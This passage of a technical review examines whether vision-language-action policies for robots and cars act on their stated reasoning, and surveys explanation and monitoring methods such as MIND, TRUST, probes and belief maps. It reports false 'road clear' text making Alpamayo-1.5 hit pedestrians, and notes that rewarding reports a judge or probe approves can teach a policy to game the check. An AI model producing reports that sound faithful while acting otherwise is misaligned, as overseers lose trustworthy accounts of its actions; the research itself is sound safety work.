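ORION's text affects its path, but not through its meaning. ORION moved forward slightly more when told to stop than when told to accelerate. Nguyen and colleagues inserted a text that ORION had written before braking, although the text recommended maintaining speed. This shortened the predicted path by 0.426 metres. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.417 metres, and the word "depicts" repeated in place of the text shortened it by 0.818 metres. Very long strings of "depicts" shortened it by several metres.

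Yet ORION looked better than the Alpamayo models when the researchers compared text and behaviour without changing anything. They classified both as accelerating, maintaining speed or slowing down, and counted a match if their possible meanings overlapped. ORION's text matched its behaviour 74% to 100% of the time, depending on the scene and the distance to the obstacle. Alpamayo-1.5's match rate fell to 13% as it approached a stopped car in its lane.

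Nguyen and colleagues attribute this low rate mainly to timing. The Alpamayo models brake early and are already crawling when the stated intent is still to slow down, so the scoring counts a mismatch even though the car has already slowed as stated. The split between ORION and Alpamayo-1.5 resembles the one Manalu and colleagues found between AutoVLA and Alpamayo-1.5.

A policy that follows its text can also follow false text. Nguyen and colleagues put real obstacles on the road and gave Alpamayo-1.5 false text stating that the road was clear. It hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. When it used its own text, it stopped every time. The false text had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane, so the image can override the text if the obstacle is conspicuous enough.

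These effects are probably larger than they would be on real roads. The Alpamayo models learned from real driving, and CARLA's unfamiliar images may have made them rely more on text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes as upper limits, but they expect the direction of the effects to hold elsewhere. *When Reasoning Helps Action* supports this, since it used a different simulator and Alpamayo-1.5 also responded to corrected text there.

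*Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) analysed 300 Alpamayo-R1 outputs across 100 driving scenarios. The model's text matched the scene only 42.5% of the time, and the average consistency between its reasoning and its action was 48.3%. The paper also reports 94 missed pedestrians. These are serious faults in text that a passenger might rely on. But Alpamayo-1.5's results show that low consistency doesn't mean the text has little influence on the path.

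### Cutting the reasoning short

Duan and colleagues applied their action faithfulness measure, which cuts the reasoning short instead of replacing it, to ECoT and to their faster versions of it. If A is the action after the full text and A_i is the action after only the first i parts, the score is

AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the two commands. For example, if A is (3, −1, 0) and A_i is (1, −1, 2), the score is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4.

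Over 1,000 steps in LIBERO, the version that generates all parts in parallel scored about as high as the original for most parts of the text. It scored slightly lower when it acted before listing the visible objects. The asynchronous version, which updates its text in the background, generally scored lower, probably because its text is older when the robot moves.

With no reasoning at all, all the versions chose nearly the same action as with the full reasoning, so they scored especially low. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because ECoT was built on OpenVLA, which can act without reasoning text. If so, the higher scores after partial reasoning may only mean that unfinished reasoning disrupts the policy more than no reasoning does.

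The asynchronous version scored lower than the original but completed more of its tasks on a real arm, 70.0% compared with 64.0%. A robot can evidently do well with text that has less influence on each movement. The method would provide more evidence about intent if the researchers also finished the interrupted text with a different goal and checked whether the robot pursued it.

### Choosing an action that fits the plan

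Developers can also accept that a policy may not follow its text and check each movement before the robot makes it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, propose a method called SEAL, which doesn't retrain the policy. They tested it on a version of π0 that they had trained to write a plan before acting, using the same recipe as OneTwoVLA. SEAL works in three steps:

1. The policy writes its next subtask, such as "pick up the soup", and generates ten candidate action sequences. Each one continues until the policy wants to write again.
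2. A simulator predicts the result of each sequence.
3. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, compares images of the result with the subtask and answers yes or no. The robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

Wu and colleagues developed SEAL because they found the plans more reliable than the movements. On familiar tasks, one version of their policy wrote correct plans every time but failed some tasks by grasping poorly or picking up the wrong object. The table shows success rates in percent for policies trained on their largest dataset, with 50 trials per task.

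| Test | π0, no text | Policy with text plans | Text plans and SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 85 | 89 | 97 |
| Reworded instructions | 73 | 86 | 95 |
| Objects described differently | 72 | 81 | 91 |
| Added or exchanged objects | 84 | 91 | 98 |
| New camera view and background | 28 | 25 | 45 |
| New combinations of known tasks | 16 | 38 | 53 |

SEAL improved every average in the table, most with a new camera view. It helped policies trained on smaller datasets less. On new combinations, the policy trained on the smallest dataset succeeded 18% of the time without SEAL and 16% with it.

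SEAL can choose only among the movements the policy proposes. If each of ten candidates had an independent 25% chance of working and the checker were perfect, SEAL would succeed about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). With the new camera view, it raised success from 25% to only 45%. The checker makes some mistakes, especially about whether the gripper is touching an object, but the candidates probably also tend to fail in the same way. For example, if the policy mistakes the cream cheese for the soup, all ten may reach for the cream cheese.

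SEAL also had an advantage in these experiments that it wouldn't have on a physical robot. Wu and colleagues predicted each outcome by running the action in copies of the simulator they used to test the robot. The predictions were therefore nearly perfect, and a failed candidate had no consequences. On a real robot, the predictions would have to come from a learned model or a digital replica of the scene, either of which would have errors. Each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds, although running the queries in the background keeps the average delay to about a third of a second per step.

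SEAL corrects mismatches between the stated plan and the result, but it doesn't show whether the plan influenced any of the ten candidates. If a policy ignored its text, half of its candidates might pick up the soup and the other half the butter. When the text says "soup", SEAL would discard the butter candidates, and the robot would appear to follow its plan perfectly.

The complete system would respond to the words. If someone changed "soup" to "butter", the checker would choose a butter attempt instead. That could be enough for an operator who wants to steer the robot. But the text still wouldn't explain why the policy proposed the other attempts, and if the plan were wrong, SEAL would help the robot carry it out. TRUST corrects the text but can't make the policy act on it. Using the two together might help a policy such as DeepThinkVLA, if some of its candidate movements fit the corrected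 text.

### Why the policies respond differently

The experiments show that these policies differ in how they use text, but they don't isolate the causes. The clearest evidence is that Alpamayo-1.5 slows down much more than Alpamayo-R1 when the text calls for braking, even though the two have the same architecture. Architecture alone therefore can't explain how strongly a policy follows its text.

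Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, which Alpamayo-1.5's developers used specifically to improve the match between text and action. This is plausible, but Alpamayo-1.5 also has a stronger vision-language network and more training data. The intervention results show that the text's influence increased, but not which of the three changes caused the increase.

DeepThinkVLA's reward may explain why its actions depend so little on its text. A movement based on false text is likely to fail, and about 30% of the policy's claims about holding an object were wrong. Practice that rewards only success might therefore teach it to rely on the camera images more than on its text. This is conjecture, but researchers could test it by replacing the policy's text before and after the practice stage. If the explanation is right, the policy should follow its text less closely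 after practice.

The training labels may also affect whether actions follow the stated intent. According to *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), each text in that model's training data is tied to a specific driving decision and mentions only the causes of that decision, leaving out later events because the model couldn't have seen them. The dataset combines automatic labelling with human review. DeepThinkVLA learned from model-written text about each frame, checked automatically for format and consistency over time. A policy should be more likely to use text that reliably distinguishes one action from another, but nobody has trained the same policy on both kinds of label to measure the effect.

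How each policy connects text to action could also contribute. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* reports that every layer of the Alpamayo models' action expert has access to the internal states of both the written text and the images. ORION's planning vector, by contrast, might keep traces of the text's length and vocabulary but lose its meaning, which would fit ORION's response to "depicts". Direct access to the text isn't enough, though, because DeepThinkVLA's action decoder has it and still barely follows the text.

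Finally, text may affect actions more in driving because more than one action is often reasonable. On an open road, a car can reasonably speed up, hold its speed or slow down, and the text can determine which it does. In a LIBERO-Plus task, the instruction already names the object, and the image usually shows whether the gripper should open or close next. DeepThinkVLA's text may have little effect on its actions because the text rarely adds necessary information. To test this, researchers could place two equally suitable objects in front of the arm, leave the instruction vague, and change only the object named in the model's text.

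## Explaining a policy after the fact

Someone who has to explain a policy that doesn't report its own intent, such as an accident investigator, may be unable to retrain it to do so and will then need an after-the-fact explanation. Some methods use only the policy's behaviour, while others examine the numbers inside its network.

### Summaries of what a robot does

Hayes and Shah published an early method for explaining robot controllers in 2017. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A person chooses statements that are true or false in each state, such as "the robot has the part". A program then counts how often each action follows each combination of true and false statements. The program can use these counts to answer when the robot takes a certain action, why it took that action in a given state, and what it will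 do under given conditions. For example, it might report that the robot moves north when it is south of the delivery area and has the part.

Such an answer gives the circumstances of an action but not its goal. In the bowl example, the answer would be that the gripper closes when it is around the rim, which an observer can already see.

### Policy graphs with desires and intentions

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues add goals to these summaries. They tested their method on software agents in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen where two agents put onions in a pot, cook soup and deliver it. The method has six steps:

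1. A program records the agent's states and actions, in this case over 1,500 episodes.
2. A person chooses the facts that describe a state, such as what the agent is holding and whether the pot is empty.
3. The program counts what follows each state. This gives P(s′, a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s and ends up in state s′. The states and the transitions between them form the policy graph.
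4. The person guesses the agent's desires. Each desire d consists of a set of states S_d and an action a_d that fulfils the desire there. For "deliver soup", these are the states in which the agent holds soup and faces the serving counter, and the action "interact".
5. For every state, the program calculates the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire:

   I_d(s) = Σ_p P(p) · P(a_d | last state of p),

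   where the sum runs over all paths p from s to a state in S_d.
6. The person sets a commitment threshold C. The method attributes an intention to the agent only where I_d(s) is at least C.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a robot's gripper is above a bowl. The robot lowers the gripper around the rim 80% of the time, and when it does, it closes the gripper 90% of the time. If it can't try again, I_d is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A threshold of 0.5 would give the explanation "it intends to grasp the bowl", while a threshold of 0.8 would give none.

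A higher threshold makes the explanations more dependable but leaves more behaviour unexplained. The researchers therefore measure how often the agent has an attributed intention and how likely it is to fulfil it. In one kitchen, with a threshold of 0.5, an agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time and a 91% chance of fulfilling it. In another kitchen, agents that specialised in delivering soup had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time.

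Periods with no attributed intention can also be informative. One agent had none for about 80 steps, and the researchers found that it was stuck because its partner hadn't passed it a plate.

However, the method measures what an agent is likely to accomplish, which may differ from what it is trying to do. A robot that reaches for the bowl every time and always misses would have an I_d of zero for grasping it. An agent that chose its actions at random scored well on fulfilment, because from a few states random moves usually fulfil a desire. The agent spent less than 0.1% of its time in those states, so measuring how often the method attributes an intention exposes this case. But if a robot regularly knocks over a glass on its way to the bowl, and someone proposes "knock over the glass" as a desire, the method would confirm it, and measuring how often it attributes an intention wouldn't expose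 the error.

The choice of facts in step 2 also matters. To check this choice, the researchers built copies of each agent that choose actions with the probabilities in the graph. In one kitchen, copies whose graph left out the partner's position appear to have scored nothing, while copies whose graph included it did about as well as the original agent. The two intention measures were nearly the same for all of these graphs, so good scores on them don't show that a graph includes the facts the agent acts on.

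### A decision tree that a language model puts into words

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, use a program to find the relevant facts. They first train a decision tree to imitate the policy by choosing each action through a series of simple tests, such as whether there is rubble in the room. Training alternates between letting the tree act and correcting it with the policy's choices, so the explainer must be able to query the policy as well as watch it.

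To explain an action, a program follows the decision tree from the top to that action and lists the tests along the way. A language model receives this list, a description of the task and some examples, and writes the explanation.

The researchers mainly tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue task on a grid, where an engineer removes rubble and a medic treats victims. They scripted the agents' behaviour, so they knew the true reason for every action. A "rescue" agent clears rubble as soon as it finds it, while a "search" agent explores every room first. In some states, both would make the same move for different reasons. The table shows how often GPT-4 explained those moves correctly. Each row covers 20 states.

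| Agent's behaviour | What GPT-4 received about it | Strategy correct | Goal correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | Tests from the tree | 90% | 85% |
| Rescue | Sample of states and actions | 60% | 75% |
| Rescue | Nothing | 70% | 75% |
| Search | Tests from the tree | 90% | 35% |
| Search | Sample of states and actions | 0% | 0% |
| Search | Nothing | 0% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 assumed that the agent would clear rubble immediately, as a person might, so it did fairly well on the rescue agent but never explained the search agent correctly. Adding the tree largely corrected its account of the strategy. For the search agent, though, GPT-4 still gave the wrong goal in most of these states, and the goal is the part of the explanation closest to the local objective that a built-in report is supposed to state.

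In a study with 29 participants, people predicted the agent's next move better with the tree-based explanations than with no explanation or with explanations based on sampled behaviour. They did about as well with explanations written by a human expert. This is good evidence that the tree-based explanations are useful, but participants didn't significantly prefer them to the ones based on sampled behaviour. Some liked the sampled-behaviour explanations despite recognising that they didn't fit the agent's strategy, reasoning that they could be true of another agent. Participants also didn't reliably detect false statements, so an operator's approval is weak evidence that an explanation is right.

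Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the tree may not match the policy's real decision process. They argue that an explanation only has to be faithful enough for its purpose, just as people can predict what a pet will do without an accurate theory of its mind. This argument is reasonable in familiar situations. But if every bowl in the recordings had a red sticker, a tree that tests for the sticker would imitate the policy as well as one that tests for the bowl. The two trees would make different predictions only when the robot met an unfamiliar object.

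The tree is also hard to apply to VLAs because it needs structured facts as input rather than images. Another program would have to extract those facts from the camera images, and its mistakes would end up in the explanation.

### Activating "fast" and "slow" inside a network

An explainer with access to the network can look for the concepts it uses. *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* does this with the feed-forward layers, which make up a large part of the network. The output of such a layer is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

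FFN(x) = Σ_i f_i(x) · w_i.

The vectors w_i stay the same for every input, and only the weights f_i(x) change. Each w_i makes certain words in the model's vocabulary more likely, so a person can read those words and guess what the vector represents. The researchers collected one group of vectors whose top words related to fast movement and another group for slow movement. They then fixed the weights of one group at a constant value while OpenVLA controlled a simulated robot.

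The experiment covered ten long tasks, each run ten times per setting. On average, the robot's hand moved 27.73% further with the "fast" group active than with the "slow" group. The effect varied a lot. In the best setting the difference was 148.54%, but the standardised effect sizes ranged from about −0.09 to 1.42, so at least one comparison showed practically no effect in the expected direction. The average compares the two groups with each other, not with an unmodified robot, so it doesn't show whether one group sped the robot up or the other slowed it down.

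The effect also depends on which layers contain the activated vectors. Activating vectors related to "up" throughout the network moved the hand by an average of 0.098 in the measured direction. Activating only those in the late layers moved it by 0.086, and activating only those in the early layers moved it by 0.007.

These results are better evidence than a list of words, because changing the concept changed the movement. But they don't explain any particular movement. If a robot slows down near a glass on its own, the cause may be the "slow" vectors or something else. To find out, a researcher would have to check whether these vectors were active then, and whether suppressing them would have kept the robot from slowing down.

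### How a sparse autoencoder separates concepts

One weight in a network often contributes to several concepts, and one concept is often spread over many weights. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a long list of internal numbers as a sum of a few ingredients from a large dictionary. The ingredients are called features, and each is a direction u_i with a strength α_i. Training minimises

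‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ_i α_i,

where x is the original list and x̂ is the version rebuilt from the features. The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second, weighted by λ, rewards using little of the dictionary.

For example, suppose the list is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the list from the first two directions with strengths 3 and 4, or from the third alone with strength 5. Both methods rebuild it exactly, but training favours the second because its total strength is 5 rather than 7. If the network represents "the gripper is about to close" along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the autoencoder then has a single feature for that concept.

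In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) use such features in a method called MIND. They apply it to three VLAs (OpenVLA, π0.5 and LingBot-VLA), with dictionaries four times as large as the layer each dictionary describes.

The features come without names. In earlier work, a person usually named a feature by looking at the moments when it was strongest and describing what they had in common. MIND instead starts from a fixed list of concepts. Some describe the state, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe the coming action, such as "gripper closing next". A feature gets a concept's name only if the concept is true nearly every time the feature is active and the feature is active in enough of the moments when the concept is true. The name must then pass the same test on new recordings, where the concept must be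 true at least 90% of the time the feature is active.

On OpenVLA, some names also held on a task that MIND had never processed. Single neurons, random directions and the features of an untrained copy of the network yielded no valid names. According to Ahmed and colleagues, a 2026 study by Swann and colleagues was more pessimistic, finding that fewer than one in two hundred OpenVLA features were general and that the rest responded to a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the difference to method, because Swann and colleagues averaged all of a frame's internal vectors before looking for features.

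### Testing whether the named features move the arm

To test whether a feature influences the policy's actions, the researchers held it at a high value while the policy controlled a simulated robot. On OpenVLA, this worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The arm moved in the named direction in at most 25% of steps before the change and in at least 92% afterwards. Holding other features or random directions at comparable strength had little effect.

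On π0.5, the features also moved the arm along the named axis, but in the opposite direction. The arm normally moved in the positive x direction in 36% of steps, but in only 6% when the researchers held the feature named for that direction at a high value, compared with 48% for random features. They argue that the name is still correct because the feature predicts movement in that direction, and that the reversal comes from how π0.5 encodes its decisions.

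That may be true, but it shows that a label can be good for prediction and still mislead someone who uses it for control. An operator who strengthened the feature to move the arm right would see it move left.

The tested concepts are also narrower than an intent. Like RT-H's language motions, they cover only the arm's next direction and the gripper's next command.

### How well MIND detects and explains failures

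MIND detects failures by tracking the named features over time. For each feature, it records whether the feature is active, how often it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it switches on and off. A linear model turns these numbers into a failure score, and MIND raises an alarm if the score stays above a threshold for several frames.

The table compares this monitor with one that uses all the internal numbers of the same layers, named or not. Each value is the probability that the monitor gives a failed attempt a higher score than a successful one, so 0.5 is chance.

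| Policy and test | All internal numbers | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation, "Spatial" tasks | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OpenVLA, simulation, "Object" tasks | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| OpenVLA, simulation, "Goal" tasks | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulation, lifting a pot | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| LingBot-VLA, simulation, clicking a bell | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid on a stove | 0.74 | 0.70 |
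| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.61 | 0.60 |

Restricting the monitor to named features does little to reduce its performance. For π0.5 in simulation, the restricted monitor caught 99% of failures, compared with 95% for the other monitor, and gave false alarms in 3% of successful attempts, compared with 6%. It also reacted sooner, typically 10 steps after the failure began instead of 25.

The recordings partly explain the weaker results. For LingBot-VLA, the researchers scored only the opening frames of each attempt, because failed attempts always run to the time limit and their length would reveal the outcome. Most failures with the pot happen after those frames. On the real robot, an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds, so the monitors had few examples of failure to train on, and their results can't be distinguished from chance. A variant of MIND that the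 researchers had chosen in advance did better on the stove task, catching 8 of 11 failures with one false alarm.

Because the score is a sum, the researchers can calculate how much each concept contributed to an alarm. A language model then turns the most important concepts into a short note. In their example, a gripper closes before it reaches the bowl. An observer can't tell whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or decided to close too early. If "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the note reports a premature decision.

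This example depends on a feature being inactive, which is weaker evidence than a feature being active. The naming test ensures that the bowl is nearly always close when its feature is active, but the feature may still be inactive when the bowl is close, because the test's second requirement only excludes chance matches. The network may represent the bowl's position through other, unnamed features. On the real robot, the researchers could recover every concept from the network with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal numbers, although many of these concepts had no named feature.

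The notes were much less accurate than the alarms. They gave the right type of failure in 15 of 48 cases for OpenVLA, in about a third of cases for π0.5 in simulation, and in 3 of 8 scorable stove failures. A mechanical rule applied to the same simulated records did about as well as the language model. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the list of concepts is too limited to distinguish the types of failure. At present, MIND is a good alarm for simulated robots, but an operator shouldn't rely on its diagnosis.

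### A target the network contains but does not pursue

Probes are popular because they often succeed. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading it can be to conclude that the tomato sauce is a robot's goal because a classifier can read "tomato sauce" from its policy's internal numbers.

One experiment placed several objects within a robot's reach and changed only the target in the instruction. For instance, a policy that had learned to pick up the tomato sauce was told to pick up the BBQ sauce in the same scene. The experiment tested two VLAs and two world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will change. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the robot went for each object.

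| Setting | Policy | Object named in the instruction | Original object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 |

The robots overwhelmingly went for the object that belonged to the familiar scene, but probes on the two VLAs identified the newly named object almost perfectly. Someone relying on these probes to explain the robot's behavior would have said it was going for the BBQ sauce while the arm was reaching for the tomato sauce.

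The probes' success is not very surprising, because their input is the network's internal states at the instruction's own words. Such a probe would fail only if the network erased a word's meaning. Still, someone who looked at the probes' accuracy alone would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the robot's goal.

The instruction influenced the policies' movements without determining which object the robot chose. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.0% to 11.7% on one set of tasks and from 98.2% to 64.9% on the set with the swapped objects. Changing the target also changed the action predictions that the researchers read from the network's intermediate layers.

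Jiang and colleagues looked inside the networks for the reason. Using a measure based on attention, they estimated that the instruction contributed 26% to 28% of the input to π0.5's actions in the LIBERO simulations and about 10% on the real robot. Training on the specific tasks had also made the network's representation of instructions vary more with the scene and less with the target. They don't claim that either of these effects caused the failures.

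As with a latent intent, editing the internal representation of the target would be a better test than reading it. In MIND, Ahmed and colleagues edited motion features this way, but only to test directions of movement, not the choice of an object.

### Why values do not reveal the expected outcome

All these methods assume that the goal left some trace in the robot's behaviour or its network. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) argues that one kind of agent loses part of that trace during training.

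Their argument is about reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. Many such agents learn a value Q(s, a), the total reward they can expect after taking action a in state s. By an agent's intention, Yau and colleagues mean the future states that it expected when it arrived at this value. The argument runs as follows:

1. The explainer has only the learned values.
2. A value adds up the rewards of an expected future and doesn't record which states they came from.
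3. If a task has several best policies, different futures can have the same total reward.
4. A method that works from the values alone must give the same answer for all of these futures, so it will be wrong about some of them.

Yau and colleagues prove this with one example, a start state from which two routes both earn a total reward of 2. Because the totals are equal, you can't tell from the start state's value which route the agent expects to take.

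The loss is easier to see in a robot example. Suppose a robot must first move forward and can then grasp either a bowl or a spoon. Either grasp earns a reward of 10. Robot A always breaks the tie by choosing the bowl, and robot B by choosing the spoon.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of moving forward | 10 | 10 |
| Value of then grasping the bowl | 10 | 10 |
| Value of then grasping the spoon | 10 | 10 |
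| Expected outcome of moving forward | Holding the bowl | Holding the spoon |

The two robots have exactly the same values and expect different outcomes. No analysis of the values, however clever, could tell them apart.

### What the argument leaves open

Yau and colleagues conclude that no post-hoc method could produce such explanations, but their proof covers only methods that work from the values alone.

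An explainer who can run robot A will see it pick up the bowl. One who has a model of the world and knows how the robot breaks ties can often work out what will happen without running it, by repeatedly selecting the action with the highest value and calculating the next state. One who can read the rest of the network may be able to use probes and sparse autoencoders to find information that the final values lack.

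The theorem also doesn't apply directly to most VLAs, which learn from demonstrations and have no such value function. It is more relevant to a signal like LM-X's return-to-go, where −300 could mean that the robot is 300 steps from finishing with either the bowl or the spoon.

The first two objections have a good reply. Running a robot shows what happens, which may differ from what the robot learned to expect in training, and investigators are often looking for exactly these mistaken expectations. Yau and colleagues trained a blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games. It stopped drawing cards too early because it had learned to expect that another card would put it over the limit. A simulation with a normal deck would show the true risk of drawing, not the exaggerated risk behind the agent's choice.

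### Collecting the expectations during training

Yau and colleagues' remedy is to record the expected future while the agent learns. Next to each value, they store a belief map H(s, a), which lists how often the agent expects to visit every state and take every action there, with later visits counting less if the agent discounts the future. Both are updated at the same time:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · Q(s′, a*)]

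H(s, a) ← (1 − α) · H(s, a) + α · [1_{s,a} + γ · H(s′, a*)]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and a* is the action with the highest value in s′. The learning rate α sets how far each new experience changes the old estimate, and γ sets how much the future counts. The second rule is the same as the first, except that it adds one visit, written 1_{s,a}, instead of a reward.

For robot A, the map for moving forward contains one visit to "grasp the bowl" and none to "grasp the spoon". For robot B, it is the other way round. Multiplying the visits by their rewards gives 10 for both robots, so the difference between them is visible in the maps but not in the values.

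Yau and colleagues prove that if H and Q both start at zero, the visits in H, multiplied by their rewards, always add up to Q. Every update changes the two in the same proportions, so they continue to agree. This agreement alone wouldn't identify the right future, since the maps of A and B both add up to 10. The map is informative because it is learned from the same experiences and choices as the values.

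In a simulated taxi task, comparing the maps for an agent's best and second-best actions revealed two different routes that were equally good. The maps are only a readout and don't influence the agent's choices.

The proof holds only when the agent stores its values in a table. A neural network starts from random numbers, so the values and the map may disagree from the beginning, although the researchers still obtained informative maps with small networks. For a robot with cameras, the larger problem is the map's size, because it needs an entry for every possible state and action. Yau and colleagues suggest listing a few human concepts instead, such as "holding the bowl", though someone would again have to choose them.

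An engineer could also fit a similar map after training by running the finished policy and counting the states it visits. For the blackjack agent, though, that map would show how often the agent actually loses after taking another card. It would miss the exaggerated expectation the agent learned from the old games, which someone would have had to record during training.

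## Built-in and after-the-fact reports compared on the same policy

Belief maps and built-in reports both require planning before training, while most after-the-fact methods can be applied later, when someone has a question. The fairest way to choose between built-in and after-the-fact reports would be to use both on one robot policy in the same episodes. As of October 2026, no published study appears to compare a built-in report, an outside narrator and an internal probe in this way. The closest experiment tests a language model that decides when to speak in a conversation, and several robot studies cover parts of the question.

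### Where the methods differ

An outside narrator is a separate model that watches the robot and describes what it is doing. The table compares typical narrators with built-in reports and internal probes.

| | Built-in report | Outside narrator | Internal probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available before the action | Yes, if the policy generates it first | Only as a prediction | Yes, if it reads the network early enough |
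| Draws on | The policy's observations and internal features | Video, instruction and past movements | The policy's internal features |
| Works on a finished policy | Only after further training | Yes | Yes, with access to the network |
| Labels needed | Intent labels for the training recordings | Few or none | Labelled examples of each concept |
| Delay for the robot | Milliseconds for a number, up to seconds for long text | None, if it runs separately | Very little |
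| Likely error in an unfamiliar scene | A familiar label for an unfamiliar movement | The reason a person would have had | No concept for what is new |

Adding outputs late, as in one LM-X comparison, can make the first and last columns hard to tell apart. If an engineer freezes the policy and trains only the new output, the result is a probe that produces a readable report. If the training also changes the policy, the report is built in, but it no longer describes the original policy.

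### The case for a built-in report

An operator can read a built-in report while there is still time to change the action. On some tasks, correcting the report's text can help a robot succeed despite receiving the wrong instruction. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) recovered 47.8 percentage points of lost success this way. An operator who reads an outside narrator's prediction can stop the robot but can't correct its plan by editing the prediction.

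A second model can also check text before the robot moves. TRUST, the monitor from *When Reasoning Helps Action*, does this without reading the policy's internal numbers. It agreed with the judge on 88.9% of Alpamayo-1.5's texts and 85.4% of DeepThinkVLA's. For Alpamayo-1.5, it flagged 86.4% of the incorrect texts and 10.3% of the correct ones. Since about 24% of the texts were incorrect, roughly one alarm in four was false. When a different model judged 100 of the scenes, TRUST caught only 71.2% of the incorrect texts.

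This combines a built-in report with an outside monitor on the same unchanged policy, which most robot studies don't do. But TRUST evaluates only the text, and using it to correct the text increased Alpamayo-1.5's computing time by about 81%.

### The case for explaining from outside

An after-the-fact method can explain the policy that caused an accident. Retraining that policy to report its intent would produce a different policy, which might not make the same mistake. Xu and colleagues describe DIARC-OpenVLA, which uses probes to read symbolic states from OpenVLA's hidden layers without altering the model.

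The investigator can also ask about something that nobody thought to label. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) argues that investigators must change the real inputs and follow the effects through the rest of the episode to find out when a policy needs each kind of input. For example, if hiding the wrist camera makes a robot miss the bowl, the investigator learns that the grasp depended on that camera. A policy that only learned to write "pick up the bowl" would not have reported that dependence.

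An outside narrator may also avoid the policy's mistakes. When the ECoT policy mistook a hammer for a screwdriver, its text repeated the mistake. A narrator with better vision could have reported that the arm was heading for a hammer. The two reports together would have shown what the robot was doing and why.

Finally, built-in reports need labels for large amounts of training data, and labels made with little effort can be poor. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) used explanations written by Gemini and acknowledges that they had no formal quality control. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) concludes that reasoning helps a policy only when the reasoning labels are reliable and relevant to the action. Probes need labels too, but only for the few concepts an engineer wants to investigate.

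### Training a report to sound right

Built-in reports are the most exposed to this problem because developers can reward the policy for text that a judge approves. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026), which introduced Pinocchio, calls its consistency score a "behavioral surrogate" for faithfulness.

Explanations from an outside model can also sound convincing for reasons unrelated to the policy. *Guardian* is a vision-language model that detects failed robot manipulation and writes an analysis before its verdict. In a human check of 300 samples, *Guardian* (2025) found that the verdict matched the analysis every time, and it describes the analyses as almost perfectly faithful. At most, this shows that the analyses reflect how Guardian reached its verdicts. It is no evidence of how the robot's policy chose its movements.

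A probe can learn a shortcut, such as predicting "grasp" whenever the gripper is low. If developers rewarded a policy based on the probe's output, the policy could learn to produce the internal pattern that earns the reward without changing how it chooses actions, and the probe would no longer be an independent check.

### A policy that acts first and explains second

A policy trained to write its text after its action tokens is a borderline case, because the report is built in but comes after the action. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares this order with the usual text-first order on a simulated robot arm and on driving data from the carmaker Li Auto.

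The arm's policy, OpenVLA, was trained on 3,917 demonstrations and tested ten times on each of 90 tasks. The two driving tasks were choosing a direction in an underground car park and predicting a path to a target. The direction score is F1, which is 100 when every choice is correct.

| Test | No text | Text first | Action first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm, success | 62.0% | 67.1% | 69.2% |
| Car park, direction score | 73.49 | 72.14 | 74.50 |
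| Path to target, average error | 1.82 m | 1.83 m | 1.80 m |

Putting the action first worked best in all three tests, though the differences between the two orders were small. The arm's no-text result comes from an earlier paper, and Lin and colleagues excluded episodes in which the arm never moved, so the 62.0% may not be strictly comparable. Wulff and colleagues' earlier comparison of the two orders was too weak to support either one.

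The researchers also trained one driving model on an equal mixture of both orders. It scored 71.71 when it wrote its text before choosing a direction and 74.04 when it chose the direction first. This is better evidence about the effect of order, because the same trained network produced both scores.

They explain the gain by a greater use of the image. Their measure compares the log-probability of the correct decision d with the camera image and with a black frame:

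c = log p(d | image) − log p(d | black frame).

If the image raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.8, c is log 4, or about 1.39. The average c was 0.25 for the text-first policy and 1.27 for the action-first policy. However, a text-first policy may already have described the image in its text, so it might rely less on the image afterward.

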